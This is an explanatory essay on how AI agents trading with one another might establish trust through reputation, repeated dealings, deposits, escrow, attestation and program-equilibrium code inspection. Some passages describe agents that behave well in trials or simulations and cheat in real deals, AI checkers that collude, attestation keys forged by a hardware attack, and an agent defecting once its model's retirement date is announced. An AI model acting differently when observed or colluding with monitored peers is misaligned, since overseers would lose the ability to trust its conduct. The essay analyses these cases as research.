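# Reputation, repeated dealings and escrow as substitutes for looking inside AI agents

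## Why would AI agents look inside one another, and what could they do instead?

An AI agent is a program, today usually a large language model with tools and instructions, that carries out tasks for a person or company with little supervision. Agents increasingly deal with one another by buying data, hiring more specialised models and splitting up work. In each deal, an agent needs some reason to expect the other to do its part. One way to get it is inspection, which means examining the other agent's code, internal workings or weights (the learned numbers that determine how a neural network behaves). Without inspection, an agent can rely on the other's past conduct, the prospect of future business, money the other could lose, or an outsider who enforces the deal.

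### A table of prices for fifty cents

Suppose an agent writing a market report needs a table of shipping prices, and another agent sells such tables for 50 cents. The table is worth a dollar to the buyer, and compiling it costs the seller 25 cents in computing time. If the sale goes through, the buyer gains 50 cents and the seller gains 25. But the buyer cannot judge the table before seeing it, and once it has seen the table, it no longer needs to pay. If the buyer pays first, the seller can take the money and send nothing.

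Sales like this are close to current practice. In *AI agents are shopping like never before*, Roberts (2026) expects more of them now that agents can haggle over whether a piece of data costs 50 or 75 cents. Many agents pay through x402, a protocol that attaches a small cryptocurrency payment to a web request. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *A402* that x402 lets either side cheat. The provider does the work before the payment is final, so it may go unpaid. The payment then becomes final before the provider hands over the result, so a dishonest provider can take the money and withhold the result. Payment channels, in which two parties update a running balance and settle on the blockchain only at the end, have the same gap because the balance records how much each party is owed, not whether anyone did the work.

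It is hard to say how much of this trade takes place between strangers. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the analytics firm Chainalysis counted more than 138 million x402 payments on one blockchain, Base, by the third quarter of 2026, over 87% of them for less than 10 cents. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traced 136.7 million payments on the same blockchain up to June 2026. About 21% were fictitious, because the money went from a wallet to itself or round a closed loop, and another 64% stayed inside clusters of linked wallets. Of the $44 million that moved, between $188,000 and $20.3 million reached independent parties. So agents have the means to trade at scale, but the payment counts are poor evidence that they already trust one another.

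The sale of the table has the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side gains by cheating whatever the other does, though both do better if neither cheats. Cheating here means breaking a deal for one's own gain; game theorists call it defection. Let 1 stand for no deal at all, and count the buyer's gains in steps of 50 cents and the seller's in steps of 25. The outcomes are then as follows, with the buyer's payoff first:

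| | Seller delivers | Seller cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer pays** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Buyer cheats** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The different step sizes don't matter, since each agent compares only its own outcomes. If the seller delivers, the buyer gets 3 by cheating and 2 by paying. If the seller cheats, the buyer gets 1 by cheating and 0 by paying. The buyer does better by cheating in either case, and so does the seller, so both end up with 1 when they could have had 2. The general definition in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) shows that any four payoffs in this order produce the same result. Taking turns does not help either, because whoever moves second already has what it wanted and has no reason to keep its side of the deal, so a first mover that foresees this never starts.

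Current language models play the game much as the theory predicts. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave six models this same table of payoffs, along with three other games in which private gain conflicts with the common good. When a game lasted a single round, the models cheated throughout, whether they were large or small and with or without extended reasoning. Cheating is the better move on those payoffs, so this need not reflect malice, but it does mean that a buyer cannot count on its counterparty's goodwill.

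### How coordination could reward legible designs

Trust lets each agent in this game get 2 instead of 1, and some argue that AI agents will modify themselves to gain that difference. An agent that could prove in advance how it will act would benefit from proving a conditional policy, which is to keep the deal if the other side provably keeps it too, and otherwise cheat. If it instead proved that it would deliver no matter what, its partner could cheat and take 3. Two agents that can show each other conditional policies both get 2. Neither gains by switching to a cheating policy, because the other would see the switch and cheat too, leaving the switcher with 1. Game theorists call this kind of stable outcome, among programs that can read one another's code, a program equilibrium.

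The proof can convince the partner only if the partner can draw conclusions from what it reads, which access alone does not guarantee. Even if a developer publishes the weights of a large neural network, nobody can yet reliably work out from those billions of numbers whether the network will pay for a table of prices. An agent also needs architectural legibility, meaning an internal design that lets others work out how it will act. Research on multi-agent systems has long had a modest version of this. Some older agents store their beliefs, desires and intentions explicitly and separately, and *Agentifying Agentic AI* (2025) points out that knowing another agent's architecture helps to derive how it might react.

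The last step goes from single agents to the whole population. An agent with a legible design wins deals that an opaque agent loses, or gets better terms, so its owner earns more and other developers copy the design. An agent able to rewrite itself might make the change on its own. Legible designs would then spread even if no regulator or safety researcher asked for them. This step depends on two assumptions that are not part of the game. The extra deals must be worth at least as much as any capability lost to legibility, and the partner must have no easier way to get reassurance.

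J. Storrs Hall made an early form of the argument in *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of his book *Beyond AI*. He starts from Newcomb's Problem, a puzzle in which a near-perfect predictor rewards only those who will pass up an extra sum. To win, a player has to commit beforehand to passing it up. Hall argues that humans make similar commitments through strong emotions. A thirst for revenge makes victims pursue an attacker even when cool calculation would tell them to give up, and this deters attackers. He argues that AIs could commit themselves better, with "Open Source-like guarantees of behavior". An agent with a guarantee that others trust can benefit from cooperating in the many Prisoner's Dilemmas of social and economic life, so Hall expects a self-improving AI to keep the ability to make such guarantees rather than edit it out.

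The same chapter also makes a rival argument. Hall expects AIs to keep track of far more partners than humans can, and in finer detail, which would let them form self-selecting groups that prosper by dealing with other "nice" agents. His model is tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. It did very well in the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Hall adds that others have a very long time to discover the misdeeds of an AI with no fixed lifespan, and that a police force makes private revenge largely unnecessary. He gives open designs, long memories and police as reasons for optimism, but never asks whether one of them would make another redundant. He does think reciprocity could be threatened if AIs differ in ability much more than people do, because the strong may then have little reason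 to return favours.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably destroy humanity, suggest that AIs might inspect one another's minds to check for honesty directly. They therefore doubt that AIs would need shared property rules, which some people hope would also protect humans. They make this argument in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page in the online resource for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If inspection proves hard, AIs may redesign themselves to become "visibly and legibly trustworthy" to other AIs, or two AIs may jointly oversee the building of a third that both trust to represent them. (The computer engineer Wei Dai has made a related case for outright merger.) In Yudkowsky and Soares's view, humans would be left out because they couldn't offer a trustworthy mind design of their own or tell a sound proposal from a swindle.

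Yudkowsky and Soares concede that all this may look like a lot of hassle, but argue that the benefits could be enormous because a guarantee against betrayal opens up many deals that would otherwise be impossible. That is plausible for agents whose only other choice is to go without the deal. But the size of the incentive to redesign depends on how much more agents would gain than they could from deposits or contracts, and Yudkowsky and Soares do not make that comparison.

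### Trade without mind-reading

People and firms trade on an enormous scale without reading each other's minds. A factory ships goods on credit without seeing the customer's private deliberations because the customer wants to order again, has a credit history and can be taken to court. If arrangements like these can support a world economy among people, they might also support one among AI agents that can't look inside one another.

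The comparison needs some care, because humans are not wholly opaque. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) takes up a point by the game theorists Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass, that people who read one another's body language, and institutions that deal with one another, are better described as translucent. Banks also inspect borrowers' accounts before lending. Human commerce therefore shows only that trade can flourish with very partial inspection, not that it can flourish with none.

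A more serious difficulty is that human arrangements depend on things many agents lack. Li and colleagues note that existing financial systems assume parties have a legal or physical identity and can build lasting relationships, whereas an agent may have no legal identity and may be buying from a provider it has never dealt with. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes three settings. Inside one organisation, the deployer knows each agent directly. Between organisations that have signed up to a common framework, the agreement binds the people behind the agents. In open settings, an agent can only infer trustworthiness from behaviour, which is easy to manipulate, and there is not yet a trusted public system for issuing and checking agents' identities. This is a weakness of the alternatives in 2026, but somebody could build the missing institutions, and that may be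 easier than making neural networks interpretable.

Five arrangements can support trust without inspection. The oldest is repeated dealing, where an agent that cheats loses its partner's future cooperation. The strength of this deterrent depends on the continuation probability δ, the chance that another round follows the current one.

When partners change from deal to deal, a track record can also discourage cheating. The record is the evidence of an agent's past dealings that others can see, and strangers who see that the agent has cheated before can turn it away. An agent's reputation is what others expect of it because of this record, together with the business those expectations bring.

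An agent with no track record, or with few dealings ahead of it, can put down a deposit that it loses if it is found to have cheated. Blockchain developers usually call the deposit a stake and its seizure slashing.

Escrow protects the payment because a third party or a program holds the 50 cents until the table arrives. A program that does this on a blockchain by fixed, public rules is a smart contract, and it depends on an oracle, a source of information about events outside the blockchain.

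Finally, the two sides can submit to an authority with power over both, such as a court, an arbitrator or the platform where they met. The economist Robin Hanson has argued for relying on law this way in a world with powerful AIs.

Engineers already list inspection and its substitutes together as ways to establish trust. *Trust Without Trusting* (2026) reports that Hu and Rong's classification of trust between agents includes proof, stake, reputation and constraint, alongside what it calls briefs and claims. ERC-8004, a blockchain standard for agents that do not know one another, matches the tool to the value at risk. According to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), the design relies on client reputation for low-stakes tasks. For high-stakes tasks, it calls for validators who repeat the work with their own money at stake, cryptographic proofs of the computation, or attestation, a signed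 statement from secure hardware of which program is running. Attestation and cryptographic proofs are similar to inspection but more limited. They can establish which program ran, or that it ran correctly, but not what an illegible program will do next.

### What inspection adds

The payoffs above give a rough measure of how much inspection adds once the substitutes are in place, and in which deals. Let *s* be the share of deals in which the substitutes are enough to get both sides to 2, and suppose that in the rest the agents walk away with 1. The average payoff is then 2*s* + (1 − *s*), or 1 + *s*. Perfect and free inspection would raise the average to 2, so it adds 1 − *s*. With no substitutes, that is a full point per deal. If the substitutes work in nine deals out of ten, it is a tenth of a point. An inspection that lowers the payoff by 0.2 is then not worth doing in every deal, but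 it is still worth doing if agents limit it to the deals where the substitutes are not enough.

An average of this kind can mislead, because deals differ in size. Suppose the substitutes work in 999 deals worth 1 each to a side, and fail in one deal worth 10,000. They then cover almost every deal but miss about ten-elevenths of the value. A handful of very large deals could therefore justify legible designs even if the substitutes work for everyday purchases.

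Besides size, *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) emphasizes how easily the delegating agent can check the result. A mathematical proof or a formally verified piece of code permits what the paper calls "trustless" delegation, because the check does not depend on who did the work. Open-ended research needs either a highly trusted agent or expensive oversight. The paper also calls for stricter safeguards where nobody can undo the result, as with a financial trade or a deleted database. The table of shipping prices falls somewhere in between, since the buyer can spot-check a few entries and a wrong one costs little.

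Inspection and its substitutes also serve different purposes. Inspection shows the buyer what kind of agent it faces, while a deposit reveals almost nothing about that but changes what the agent stands to gain. If the seller loses 1.5 whenever it cheats, its payoff from taking the buyer's money falls from 3 to 1.5. That is below the 2 it gets for delivering, so even an unscrupulous seller has a reason to send the table. Economists similarly distinguish hidden types from hidden actions. *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence* (2014) states that its model of trust serves to tell good agents from bad ones, not directly to make them behave well.

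A track record does some of both jobs, since it is evidence about the agent and also an asset that the agent can lose. That evidence is about past behaviour. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) contrasts it with predicting what an agent will do, either by reading its code or by running the same code on many test inputs, and adds that mutual transparency of this kind had yet to find practical applications. Inspection can also supply a motive, though earlier than a deposit does. If partners will inspect an agent before they deal with it, its designer has a reason to make it keep its deals.

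Looking inside an agent and relying on its incentives fail under different conditions. Knowledge of an agent becomes outdated when its developer updates it, while the threat of losing a deposit or a customer deters only an agent that cares about the loss. Hall counted self-interest among the stabilising traits because a creature without it is hard to punish. Substitutes that work through incentives will not restrain a seller that is indifferent to money, or one that expects to gain more from a single betrayal than it could ever forfeit. A partner would have to identify such a seller some other way.

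## What does seeing inside another agent make possible?

By inspecting a seller before paying, a buyer could tell whether it is undeterred by fines or the loss of future customers. Two agents that will never meet again can also trade without a deposit or a court if each can read the other's code and make its own conduct depend on what it finds. Game theorists have designed several programs that work this way, and a substitute for inspection would have to match their results.

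### Cooperating only with an exact copy

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) imagined two people who each hand in a program to play the Prisoner's Dilemma for them. He started from John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Each player can therefore hand in a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and cheats otherwise.

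Suppose the buyer and the seller in the shipping table both run this program, with instructions for each role. The files match, so both keep the deal and get 2. Now the seller's owner swaps in a program that takes the money and sends nothing. The buyer's program detects that the files differ and does not pay. The seller then gets 1 if it cheats and 0 if it delivers anyway, both less than 2. The same holds for the buyer, so neither side gains by changing its program alone. The deal is stable in a single round because the penalty for cheating comes in that same round. This works only if both programs are fixed before either one acts.

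Reading code makes this outcome possible but does not guarantee it. Two programs that always cheat are also in equilibrium, since neither owner gains by being the only one to switch. Unequal deals can be stable too. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure while the others punish it. In this game, that minimum is 1. For example, one program might always keep the deal while its partner does so only 60% of the time, which gives them averages of 1.2 and 2.4 with the payoffs used here. The first agent's owner has no reason to switch, because the partner's program would respond by always cheating.

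A serious practical weakness of the exact-copy program is that two programs cheat each other if their files differ at all, even when the difference doesn't affect what they do. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, gives the example of a changed comment, a note to human readers that the computer ignores. Caspar Oesterheld, who studies cooperation between AI systems, gives the example of an extra space in *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, an interview by Filan (2026). Two programs that follow the same rule in different programming languages also cheat each other. Developers who talk beforehand can agree on one file, and copies of the same commercial model may meet often. But developers who work separately, perhaps years apart, will almost never write identical programs.

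### Cooperating on proof

A better program would respond to what its opponent does, regardless of how the opponent is written. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies one such program, called FairBot. It reads the other program and cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. Otherwise, it cheats. As long as FairBot's logic proves only true statements, no opponent can take advantage of it.

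Two FairBots also cooperate with each other, though this result is much less obvious. Each seems to need a proof that the other will cooperate, which depends on the other finding its own proof, and so on without end. Critch writes that he asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do, and all of them got it wrong at first.

The reason is a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Let P be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". FairBot's code shows that if P has a proof, then P is true, because FairBot cooperates when it finds that proof. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" can also prove P. So the proof exists, both programs find it, and both keep the deal. An owner who swaps in a cheating program gets 1 instead of 2, since FairBot then finds no proof and cheats as well.

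Barasz and colleagues mostly worked with idealised agents that could search through proofs of any length. Critch showed that the result still holds when each agent checks only proofs up to some number of characters, provided the limit is large enough. The agents can have different limits and dissimilar programs.

The outcome depends on which proof an agent looks for. Two agents that cooperate unless they can prove the other will cheat end up cheating each other, even though their policy looks more generous, because the same logic now makes the expectation of cheating fulfil itself. Such an agent does even worse against FairBot. Duclaux and colleagues proved that it cooperates while FairBot cheats, so it gets 0 and FairBot gets 3. They checked this result by computer in the proof language Lean, and it settled an open problem from 2022. An agent that relies on inspection should therefore demand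 evidence of good conduct rather than settle for a lack of evidence of bad conduct.

FairBot also cooperates with programs that would cooperate no matter what, which forgoes an extra point. Barasz and colleagues consider this a defect. Their alternative, PrudentBot, also requires proof, before cooperating, that the other program would cheat against one that always cheats. It therefore cheats unconditional cooperators, earning 3 points, but still cooperates with FairBot and with its own copies. Oesterheld is less sure that the defect matters, because a program that seems to cooperate unconditionally might be a test, with another program watching how others treat it.

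### Cooperating after a simulation

An agent could also run the other program instead of using proofs, and copy its move. But if both agents do this, each simulation starts another and the process never ends. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, found a simple fix. With a small probability ε, the agent cooperates without running a simulation. Otherwise it simulates how its opponent would play against it and copies that move. When two such agents meet, the chain of simulations eventually reaches a program that cooperates without simulating. Every program further up the chain copies that move, so both agents cooperate and get 2.

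Now suppose the buyer is a simulation-based agent with ε = 0.1 and the seller always cheats. One time in ten, the buyer pays without running the simulation, and the seller gets 3. The other nine times, the buyer sees the cheating in its simulation and refuses to pay, which leaves the seller with 1. The seller's average is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2, well below the 2 it would get by delivering. The occasional blind payment lowers the buyer's average to 0.9, only a tenth of a point less than it would get with no deal.

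For any ε, a seller that always cheats gets 3ε + (1 − ε), or 1 + 2ε, which is no more than 2 when ε is at most 1/2. Cheating only some of the time doesn't help either. If the seller delivers with probability *p*, the buyer pays with probability ε + (1 − ε)*p*, and the seller's average payoff is 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)*p*. When ε is below 1/2, this rises with *p*, so the seller does best by always delivering. At ε = 0.1, a seller that delivers half the time averages 1.6. The limit on ε depends on the payoffs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, for which the same calculation gives a limit of 2/3.

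Oesterheld compares this agent to tit-for-tat in a repeated game. Cooperating without looking corresponds to the first round, when there is no earlier move to copy, and each simulation corresponds to remembering the previous round. The chain of simulations continues with probability 1 − ε, which corresponds to the repeated game's continuation probability δ. Requiring ε to be at most 1/2 is therefore equivalent to requiring δ to be at least 1/2, the same condition that applies to tit-for-tat in an actual repeated game. More generally, Oesterheld proved that any strategy for a repeated two-player game that depends only on the opponent's last move can become a program for a single game, and that an opponent can exploit the program no more than it could exploit the strategy.

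In this model, simulation gives two strangers in a single deal the same incentives as partners who expect a long future together. Agents that already have such a future gain little from it, so inspection is most useful between agents that don't expect to deal again.

Simulation takes computing time. A chain between two of these agents contains (1 − ε)/ε simulations on average, which is 9 for ε = 0.1 and 99 for ε = 0.01. If each run of a language model cost a cent, the 9 runs would cost the seller more than a third of the 25 cents it earns in the table. A larger ε saves money but exposes the agent to more cheating. Oesterheld suggests that agents that recognise the pattern in each other's code could draw the length of the chain at random and work out the result without running every step.

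The method has another problem with more than two agents, because the number of simulations can grow without limit. If each program simulates two others with probability 1 − ε, it starts 2 − 2ε new simulations on average, which is more than one for any ε below 1/2. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solved this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which fixes how deep the simulations go before any of them starts. With shared randomness, such programs can sustain every outcome in which each player does strictly better than under punishment. Cooper and colleagues also proved that simulation without shared randomness can't sustain every outcome that exact-copy programs can. For instance, an agent may see a partner cheat in the simulation but be unable to tell whether that partner cheated first or was punishing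 someone else.

Agents can cooperate even if their developers choose different methods. Oesterheld's 2022 note shows that simulation-based agents cooperate with FairBot, and also with PrudentBot if PrudentBot makes a small allowance for their random cooperation. Only the exact-copy program is incompatible with the others.

### How much does an agent need to see?

The agents discussed so far could read each other's code in full. In practice, an agent might know only which company built its partner, or how the partner answered a few test questions. Duclaux and colleagues modelled this in November 2026 by giving each agent a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's code. The belief assigns a probability to each of eight known programs. The agent adds up the probabilities of the programs it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total reaches a threshold, which they call its caution.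 An agent with a caution of 0.8 cooperates only if it is at least 80% sure that its opponent is one of those programs.

They measured transparency as the share of the initial uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removes, from 0 for no information to 1 for certainty. They used two forms of information, one in which programs that behave alike are hard to tell apart and one in which programs with similar code are. They computed the equilibria for each level of transparency and caution, and also simulated populations in which programs that earn more become more common. Their payoffs were 3, 2, 0 and −1, so failing to make a deal and being cheated each gave one point less than in the game used here.

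With full transparency, all 1,000 simulated populations ended in full cooperation, and FairBot (under another name) survived in every one. With a larger set of programs, including two designed to cheat one particular opponent, 97.5% of populations ended in full cooperation. With partial transparency, cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency increased. At a caution of 0.8 and with information about behaviour, every equilibrium was mutual cheating when transparency was 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium existed, and every simulated population reached it. The table shows the lowest transparency at which this happened for each level of caution.

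| Caution | Information about behaviour | Information about code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

An agent that cooperates on modest evidence needs to see very little of its partner, but one that insists on certainty needs to see everything, because any lesser signal leaves some probability that the partner always cheats. When agents required strong evidence but not certainty, information about behaviour increased cooperation more than the same amount of information about code.

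These thresholds are not estimates for real AI agents. The agents in the model choose from eight short programs and know the whole list, whereas a real agent may face a design it has never heard of. For two pairs of programs, the outcome also depends on an unsolved question in logic. If the answer is the opposite of what Duclaux and colleagues assumed, high transparency still brings full cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold. (They regard cooperation as a danger in some settings, since AI systems that are supposed to check one another might collude.)

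Duclaux and colleagues also proved a more widely applicable result in the same paper. Reading code adds nothing if each owner can swap in a program that looks the same to the partner but does whatever the owner likes. If neither owner randomises between programs, the only stable outcomes are then those of the ordinary game, which here means mutual cheating. An agent could learn a great deal about its partner and still be no safer if none of it is tied to what the partner will do. For example, a seller that can tell trial runs from real sales can deliver perfectly in every trial and cheat in the real sale.

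### Reading a neural network

Language models can already reason well about short programs of the kind described above. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), models wrote programs that read each other's code, and the best models scored above 85% on a test of this reasoning. But most of today's agents are large neural networks with a thin layer of ordinary code around them. Cooper and colleagues note that proving anything about the output of such a network may be difficult or impossible. Marcellino raises the same objection to the idea that superintelligent AIs will cooperate by proving things about each other's source code. One reply to him was that AIs far more advanced than today's may no longer be neural networks, but that possibility does not help an agent that wants to buy a table of prices in 2026.

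In Filan's interview with Oesterheld, both treat the proof-based agents partly as a metaphor. Real agents might have well-founded beliefs about each other instead of proofs, and something like Löb's theorem might still hold for those beliefs. Filan is unsure whether it does, so the result about two FairBots can't yet count as a prediction about language models.

Simulation looks more promising because an agent can run its partner without understanding it. But the buyer would need the seller's weights, or access to a faithful copy, along with its instructions, memory and tools. A small difference in any of these could change what a language model does. The seller must also be unable to tell that it is being simulated, or it could behave well in the simulation and cheat in the real sale.

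### Is this the code that is running?

A seller could show the buyer honest code and run something else. Attestation is the main technical safeguard against this. Server processors from Intel and AMD support it, as do some Nvidia chips that run AI models. When a program starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded. It signs the fingerprint and a fresh random number from the buyer with a secret key from the manufacturer. The random number prevents the seller from reusing an old signature. The buyer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the code it has read. If they match, the machine has loaded that code.

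Changing a single character of the file produces a different fingerprint, so attestation on its own can only check for an exact copy, as Tennenholtz's program does. For a neural network, it can show that the machine has loaded a particular set of weights, but not how those weights respond to an offer of 50 cents. The fingerprint may also leave out instructions that the agent receives later. Attestation is more useful when many buyers have already dealt with exactly the same model and instructions, because their experience is then evidence about this copy too.

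A developer could also put the decision that matters into a short, readable program around the network. The network might choose which table to buy and what to offer, while the program controls the payment by a fixed rule. A partner could then learn a good deal about how the agent will act from attestation of that program, even though nobody can read the network. This works for promises that a simple rule can capture, such as paying when a file arrives, but is much harder for a promise to do careful research.

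The signature is only as trustworthy as the hardware. In October 2025, security researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, in which they tapped the memory of fully updated servers with equipment costing less than $1,000 and extracted secret attestation keys, which can be used to forge the signatures. The attack requires physical access to the machine, but the agent's owner has the strongest motive to forge its attestation and may well have that access. An agent on a rented server is safer in this respect, although the buyer then has to trust the company that rents out the server.

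### What disclosure gives away

Even agents that could prove everything about themselves might not want to. The seller's code may reveal that the table costs 25 cents to compile, and a buyer that knows this will offer 26. The buyer's code may reveal that the table is worth a dollar to the buyer, which would help the seller. With a full copy of its partner, an agent could also privately test thousands of messages until it found one that persuades the partner to accept a bad deal. Oesterheld observes that trading firms keep their programs secret because one firm's gain is usually another's loss. But auctioneers often publish their rules for picking a winner, so bidders can inspect the auction without the auctioneer being able to inspect them.

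Agents can limit what they reveal to each other. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* extends program equilibrium to players with private information, and lets a program disclose that information only if the other program meets certain conditions. For example, a seller's program could reveal its data sources only to a buyer whose program is committed to paying. Two agents could also send their code to a sealed program that reports only whether each will keep the deal, then deletes its copies. That would protect their secrets, but both agents would have to trust whoever wrote the program and whoever made the hardware it runs on.

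## When does the prospect of future dealings keep an agent honest?

An agent that keeps its code private can still offer a partner the chance of more business. Suppose a buyer needs a new table of shipping prices every week. If the seller takes the money once and sends nothing, it may lose every later sale to that buyer. How well this threat works depends on how much the seller gains by cheating once and how much later trade it expects.

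### One theft against all later sales

The harshest form of the threat is permanent retaliation, which game theorists call grim trigger. An agent keeps the deal until its partner cheats, and then cheats in every later round. Another round follows with probability δ, so two honest agents each expect 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + …, which adds up to 2/(1 − δ). An agent that cheats in the first round gets 3, and then 1 in each later round because both sides now cheat. Its total is 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Honesty pays at least as well if

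2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 1/2.

If δ is 0.8, a relationship lasts five rounds on average. An honest agent with an honest partner then expects 10 in total, and an agent that cheats at the start expects 7. Two agents that cheat throughout get 5 each.

The threshold is higher for an agent that gets a poor share, so giving a partner a worse deal makes it less reliable. In Tennenholtz's unequal deal, one agent cheats 40% of the time. Two agents could repeat this deal by using a coin that both can see to decide when that agent may cheat. The other agent, which must never cheat, averages only 0.2 more than it would get under retaliation, and it can gain 1 at any time by cheating. It therefore stays honest only if δ is at least 1/1.2, or about 0.83.

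These are cases of a general result called the folk theorem, so named because game theorists knew it before anyone published it. *Beyond Symmetry in Repeated Games with Restarts* (Fleischmann, Fragkia and Berker, 2025) cites versions by James Friedman from 1971 and by Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin from 1986. If δ is high enough, the players can repeat any outcome forever in equilibrium, provided it gives each of them more than it could secure under punishment. Programs that read each other's code can sustain almost exactly the same outcomes, so in principle a long enough future can replace inspection.

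The theorem shows which outcomes can last, not which one the agents will reach. Tewolde and colleagues point out that cheating in every round is also an equilibrium. But an agent loses fairly little by trying to cooperate. Suppose δ is 0.8 and the partner either retaliates permanently or always cheats. Starting honestly earns 10 against the first kind of partner and 4 against the second, while constant cheating earns 7 and 5. Honesty is then the better opening if the chance that the partner will reciprocate is more than one in four.

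### False alarms

Permanent retaliation works badly if agents sometimes mistake an honest partner for a cheat. A seller's server may fail after the payment goes through, or a file may get lost on the way. Suppose that in each round there is a 5% chance of a false alarm that ends cooperation for good. With δ = 0.8, the value *V* of honest play is

*V* = 2 + 0.8 × (0.95*V* + 0.05 × 5).

The agent gets 2 now. If another round follows, there is a 95% chance that it faces the same situation again, and otherwise it faces mutual cheating, worth 5. Solving for *V* gives about 9.17, compared to 10 without errors. Cheating at the start still yields only 7, so the threat is enough to deter it.

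False alarms do far more damage in long relationships. If δ is 0.99, honest play is worth 200 without errors and constant cheating is worth 100. The same 5% error rate reduces the value of honest play to 117, because a false alarm comes every 20 rounds on average in a relationship that should last 100. Agents that deal often with each other can therefore lose the most from an unforgiving strategy.

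The remedy is to retaliate for a while and then start afresh. An agent that cheats has to lose more from the retaliation than the 1 it gained. When δ is 0.8, it loses only 0.8 from one round of retaliation, but 0.8 + 0.64 = 1.44 from two. The table shows what each agent can expect if both return to honest play after two rounds.

| | δ = 0.8 | δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest play, no errors | 10 | 200 |
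| Honest play, 5% false alarms, two rounds of retaliation | 9.66 | 191 |
| Honest play, 5% false alarms, permanent retaliation | 9.17 | 117 |
| Constant cheating by both | 5 | 100 |

Forgiveness leaves a thinner margin of safety. With two rounds of retaliation and δ = 0.8, an agent that cheats once expects 9.39, not far below the 9.66 it gets by staying honest. A slightly larger temptation would make cheating the better choice, so the length of the punishment should depend on how much the agent stands to gain by cheating.

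The two agents also have to agree on when a punishment starts and ends. Agents playing tit-for-tat have no such agreement, so after one false alarm they take turns punishing each other and average a payoff of 1.5 a round until another error happens to break the cycle.

AI agents can store every message and payment, and signed messages stop either side from altering the record later. That rules out faulty memory, but a log of a request that timed out doesn't show whether the seller cheated or its server crashed. Nor does a log show whether a seller's table of shipping prices is correct. Agents with perfect logs will therefore still raise false alarms and miss some cheating.

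### When both sides know the last round

The threat of lost business also fails if both agents know which deal will be their last. Suppose they know they will trade exactly ten times. In the tenth round they have no later business to lose, so both cheat. Since both will cheat in the tenth round anyway, good conduct in the ninth earns nothing, and both cheat then too. The same reasoning applies to the eighth round and every earlier one, so cooperation never begins.

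Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, showed that no price premium keeps a firm honest if customers know when it will close. They also noted that this argument depends on a known date. If customers know only that every firm closes eventually, which is the case the continuation probability describes, some of them will be cheated in a firm's last period, but buying can still be worthwhile.

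AI developers publish retirement dates for their models. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model (*Model deprecations*). On November 23, 2026, it announced that Claude Opus 4.5 would retire on January 22, 2027. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline, and publishes the shutdown date in a machine-readable field. A trading partner that knows which model an agent runs on could look up the date automatically.

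Suppose an agent cared only about what it earned before its model retired. Until the retirement date was announced, it would not know which round was its last, so the prospect of future trade could keep it honest. After the announcement, the argument about the last round would apply, and cooperation could end that day. Longer notice would then mean a longer period without trust. For newer models, Anthropic gives only the earliest date they might retire, which guarantees a minimum period of future dealings without setting a final date.

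Today's commercial agents don't fit this description well, because the operator (the person or company that runs the agent) collects the money, not the model. The operator keeps the earnings and the customers when it changes models. Both companies recommend a replacement for nearly every model they retire, so the operator can switch and keep selling tables. A retirement date would matter more to an agent with goals of its own that it could pursue only while its model was running. Even then, retirement might not be permanent, since Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make past models publicly available again.

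Changing an agent's model can still disrupt an existing relationship. The new model may treat partners differently, or it may have no record that a seller cheated last month. The operator has to store the history and the rule for retaliation outside the model for a threat of retaliation to survive the change.

A more common kind of last round occurs when an operator starts an agent for one job and deletes it afterwards. The operator still has a reputation to lose if it trades under a lasting name, but if it's anonymous, its partner faces a single round, however often the operator trades under other names.

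### A name that outlives the agent

Businesses face the same problem when an owner nears retirement. In 1990, the economist David Kreps proposed a solution in which the owner sells the firm's name. A buyer will pay for the name only if its record is clean, so the owner has a reason to keep promises even in the last year before retiring.

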